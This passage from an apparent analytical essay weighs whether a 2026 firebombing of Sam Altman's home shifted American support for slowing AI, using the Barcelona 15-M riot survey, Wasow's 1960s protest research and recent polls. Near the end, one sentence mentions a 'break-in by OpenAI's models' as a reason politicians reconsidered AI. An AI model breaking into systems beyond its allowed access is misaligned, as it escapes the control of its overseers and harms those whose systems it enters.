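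By then interviewers had been visiting homes across the city for weeks to ask about political participation. They had interviewed 771 people before the riots and interviewed another 729 afterwards. Nobody had planned the interviews around a riot, and the two groups were similar in age, political interest and past voting. The first group's answers therefore show roughly what the second group would have said if the riots had not happened.

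Support for 15-M fell from 65 per cent before the riots to 55 per cent after them. The fall was 12 percentage points once Muñoz and Anduiza adjusted for remaining differences between the people surveyed before and after, including how hard they were to reach. Support for unrelated movements did not fall, so a general change of mood is an unlikely explanation. The effect was much larger in the district where the riots took place.

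Support fell by only about 7 points among people who had voted for parties close to the movement. It fell by 15.5 points among centre-left voters, who were sympathetic but less attached, and by the same amount among people who had not voted or had cast a blank ballot. To grow, a movement needs people in these last two groups, who resemble the many Americans who say they worry about AI but rank it low among the country's problems.

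The design can't separate the effect of the riots from the effects of the eviction, the police response and what politicians said about them. Support had not fallen in interviews held within two days of the outbreak, so people may have been reacting to the argument that followed as much as to the violence. But violence always comes with an argument about who is to blame, so a movement has to deal with the combined effect. The survey ended in early June, so it is unclear how long the loss of support lasted.

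The Barcelona case seems to contradict the experiments in which radicals helped moderates. One likely reason is that most residents knew 15-M but did not see the rioters as a separate faction with its own name, so they held the riots against 15-M.

### Protest and voting in the 1960s

Violence can also change elections. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, comparing how counties voted for president depending on whether a protest had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. In mostly white counties, peaceful protests nearby raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while protests in which demonstrators used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

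Such comparisons could mislead if violence broke out mainly in places where white voters were already turning to the Republicans. To address this, Wasow used rainfall, which discourages people from protesting and doesn't depend on local politics. After an assassin killed Martin Luther King Jr. on 4 April 1968, violent protests broke out in 137 places, about 95 per cent of them within a week. Wasow used that week's rainfall to predict which counties would be near a violent protest, then tested whether the prediction explained their votes in November. Economists call rainfall used this way an *instrument*, meaning something that changes the supposed cause but should affect the outcome in no other way.

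On this estimate, violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90 per cent white. As a check, Wasow repeated the analysis with rain that fell before the assassination and rain from 11 to 30 April, when few protests took place. Neither predicted the vote, as expected if rain affected it only by preventing riots.

Neighbouring counties share weather, so rain may have fallen by chance on regions that were already moving towards the Democrats. The checks make this less likely but don't rule it out. Simpler comparisons of the same protests give a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the largest figures deserve caution. Even a small loss could have mattered, though, because the election was close. Wasow simulated it 10,000 times without the April violence, assuming the violence had lost the Democrats about 2 points in affected counties.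 The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75 per cent of the simulations.

Wasow thinks newspapers spread the effect to people who never saw a protest. Peaceful protests, especially when police or white mobs attacked the marchers, led to headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights, while violent protests led to ones about riots. Something similar happened on a small scale in April 2026, when Sriram Krishnan and San Francisco's district attorney responded to the firebombing by talking about rhetoric, which had little to do with whether AI is safe.

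Other evidence is more mixed. Wasow cites work by Enos, Kaufman and Sands, who found that rioting in Los Angeles mobilised some voters and increased support for some education ballot measures. He also cites Stephan and Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns around the world succeeded about 53 per cent of the time and violent ones about 26 per cent. That gap may overstate how much tactics matter, because groups may turn to violence when they face harsher governments. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Enos cautions against applying lessons from the 1960s today, since racial tension was near its peak then and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

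The comparison with AI is weaker still. Thousands of people took part in the riots of 1968, and white voters could see them as the work of a whole movement or a whole race. By contrast, one man threw a firebomb at Altman's gate, and every well-known campaign group condemned him. These studies give good reason to expect that repeated violence by recognised campaigners would reduce support for a pause, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of a single attack by someone on the movement's fringes.

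### American opinion before and after April 2026

Americans were turning against AI before anyone attacked Altman's home. In a March NBC News poll reported by Fortune (2026), 26 per cent of voters had a positive view of AI and 46 per cent a negative one. Gallup found that month that the share of Generation Z excited about AI had fallen well below the 36 per cent it recorded earlier, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. Many of them used AI and saw its potential but were worried about it.

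Support for slower development also already existed. In a round-up of polls, Newcomer describes a September 2025 Gallup survey in which an overwhelming majority wanted more guardrails even if they slowed AI's progress. This goes further than the general support for guardrails that Quinnipiac found, because respondents accepted slower progress in return, but that is still different from wanting a halt. The round-up also includes a December YouGov survey in which 77 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could be a risk to humanity, 39 per cent of them "very concerned".

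Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports a poll of 2,000 adults taken between 21 and 23 April, less than two weeks after the firebombing made national headlines. Twenty-eight per cent had an unfavourable opinion of Altman, 18 per cent had a favourable one, and 31 per cent did not know who he was. Since almost a third of adults could not identify the target, the attack is unlikely to have transformed national opinion about AI. The poll can't show whether the attack won Altman sympathy, because Verasight did not ask the same people the same question beforehand.

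No national survey appears to have asked whether attacks on AI executives are justified. YouGov asked the nearest question in *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), a poll of 1,115 adult citizens at the end of April: "Is it ever justified for politicians to call for violence against their political enemies?" Five per cent said it sometimes is, 84 per cent said never and 11 per cent were unsure. The question concerns what politicians may say, so the results don't measure how many people approved of the firebombing.

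Online comments are not a reliable measure of public support for an attack. Fortune (2026) found that older commentators mostly wished Altman well, while comments on Instagram and TikTok heavily favoured the attacker, with remarks such as "Based do it again". This contrast may reflect how people use each platform as much as a divide between generations. Comments also miss people who are appalled but don't post.

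A proper survey would have to word its question carefully. According to PolitiFact, a Marquette poll taken days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk asked whether it was justified for Americans to resort to violence to achieve political goals. Fifteen per cent of Democrats and 6 per cent of Republicans agreed. A Reuters/Ipsos poll asked instead about violence by someone in the respondent's own party. People answering either question may think of whichever side has just been in the news. A question about attacks on AI executives should not rely on Altman's name, since many people don't recognise it.

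In September, International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) reported that 90 per cent of Americans were more fearful than excited about AI's rapid development. This figure and NBC's 46 per cent don't show that hostility doubled, because the two polls asked different questions of different people. Someone can be more fearful than excited about AI and still have a mixed or even positive view of it.

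### Did politicians use the attack?

Few politicians seem to have used the attack to argue about legislation. Krishnan came closest among opponents of regulation, because he was a White House adviser when he blamed "doomers". But he was criticising their language and did not use the firebombing to argue against a particular bill. When opponents of regulation later fought specific proposals, they mostly used other arguments. David Sacks talked about regulatory capture, and the Republicans who wanted the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres talked about China.

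Supporters of regulation had a reason not to mention the attack, because a senator who cited it as proof of public anger would seem to be rewarding the attacker. Altman responded to the attack by asking for policies to help people through economic change, though he proposed no specific law. In the autumn, the sponsors of three state AI laws called for a slower pace, citing the danger of a catastrophe.

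The charge that warnings about AI lead to violence probably also became less useful as the year went on. After Altman himself backed a slowdown in September, limits on AI were hard to dismiss as an extremist demand.

Political and public opinion both moved after April, but too much else happened for anyone to attribute the change to the firebombing. The break-in by OpenAI's models, the employees' statement on pacing and Amodei's September essay each gave politicians a better reason to reconsider than the attack did. AI's popularity had begun falling months before the attack, so a continued fall would not be evidence that the attack had an effect.

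Platformer columnist Casey Newton, writing just after the attack, called such violence "completely ineffectual" and predicted that it would not stop AI's spread. Development did continue, but that doesn't show the attack had no effect on opinion. It might have won the companies sympathy or made the campaigners look dangerous, and larger events that summer could have obscured either effect.

A pollster whose survey was already under way on 10 April could still measure the immediate effect by comparing people who answered just before that day with people who answered just after. Muñoz and Anduiza used this method in Barcelona. With 1,000 people in each group, support for a pause would have to change by more than about 4 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.
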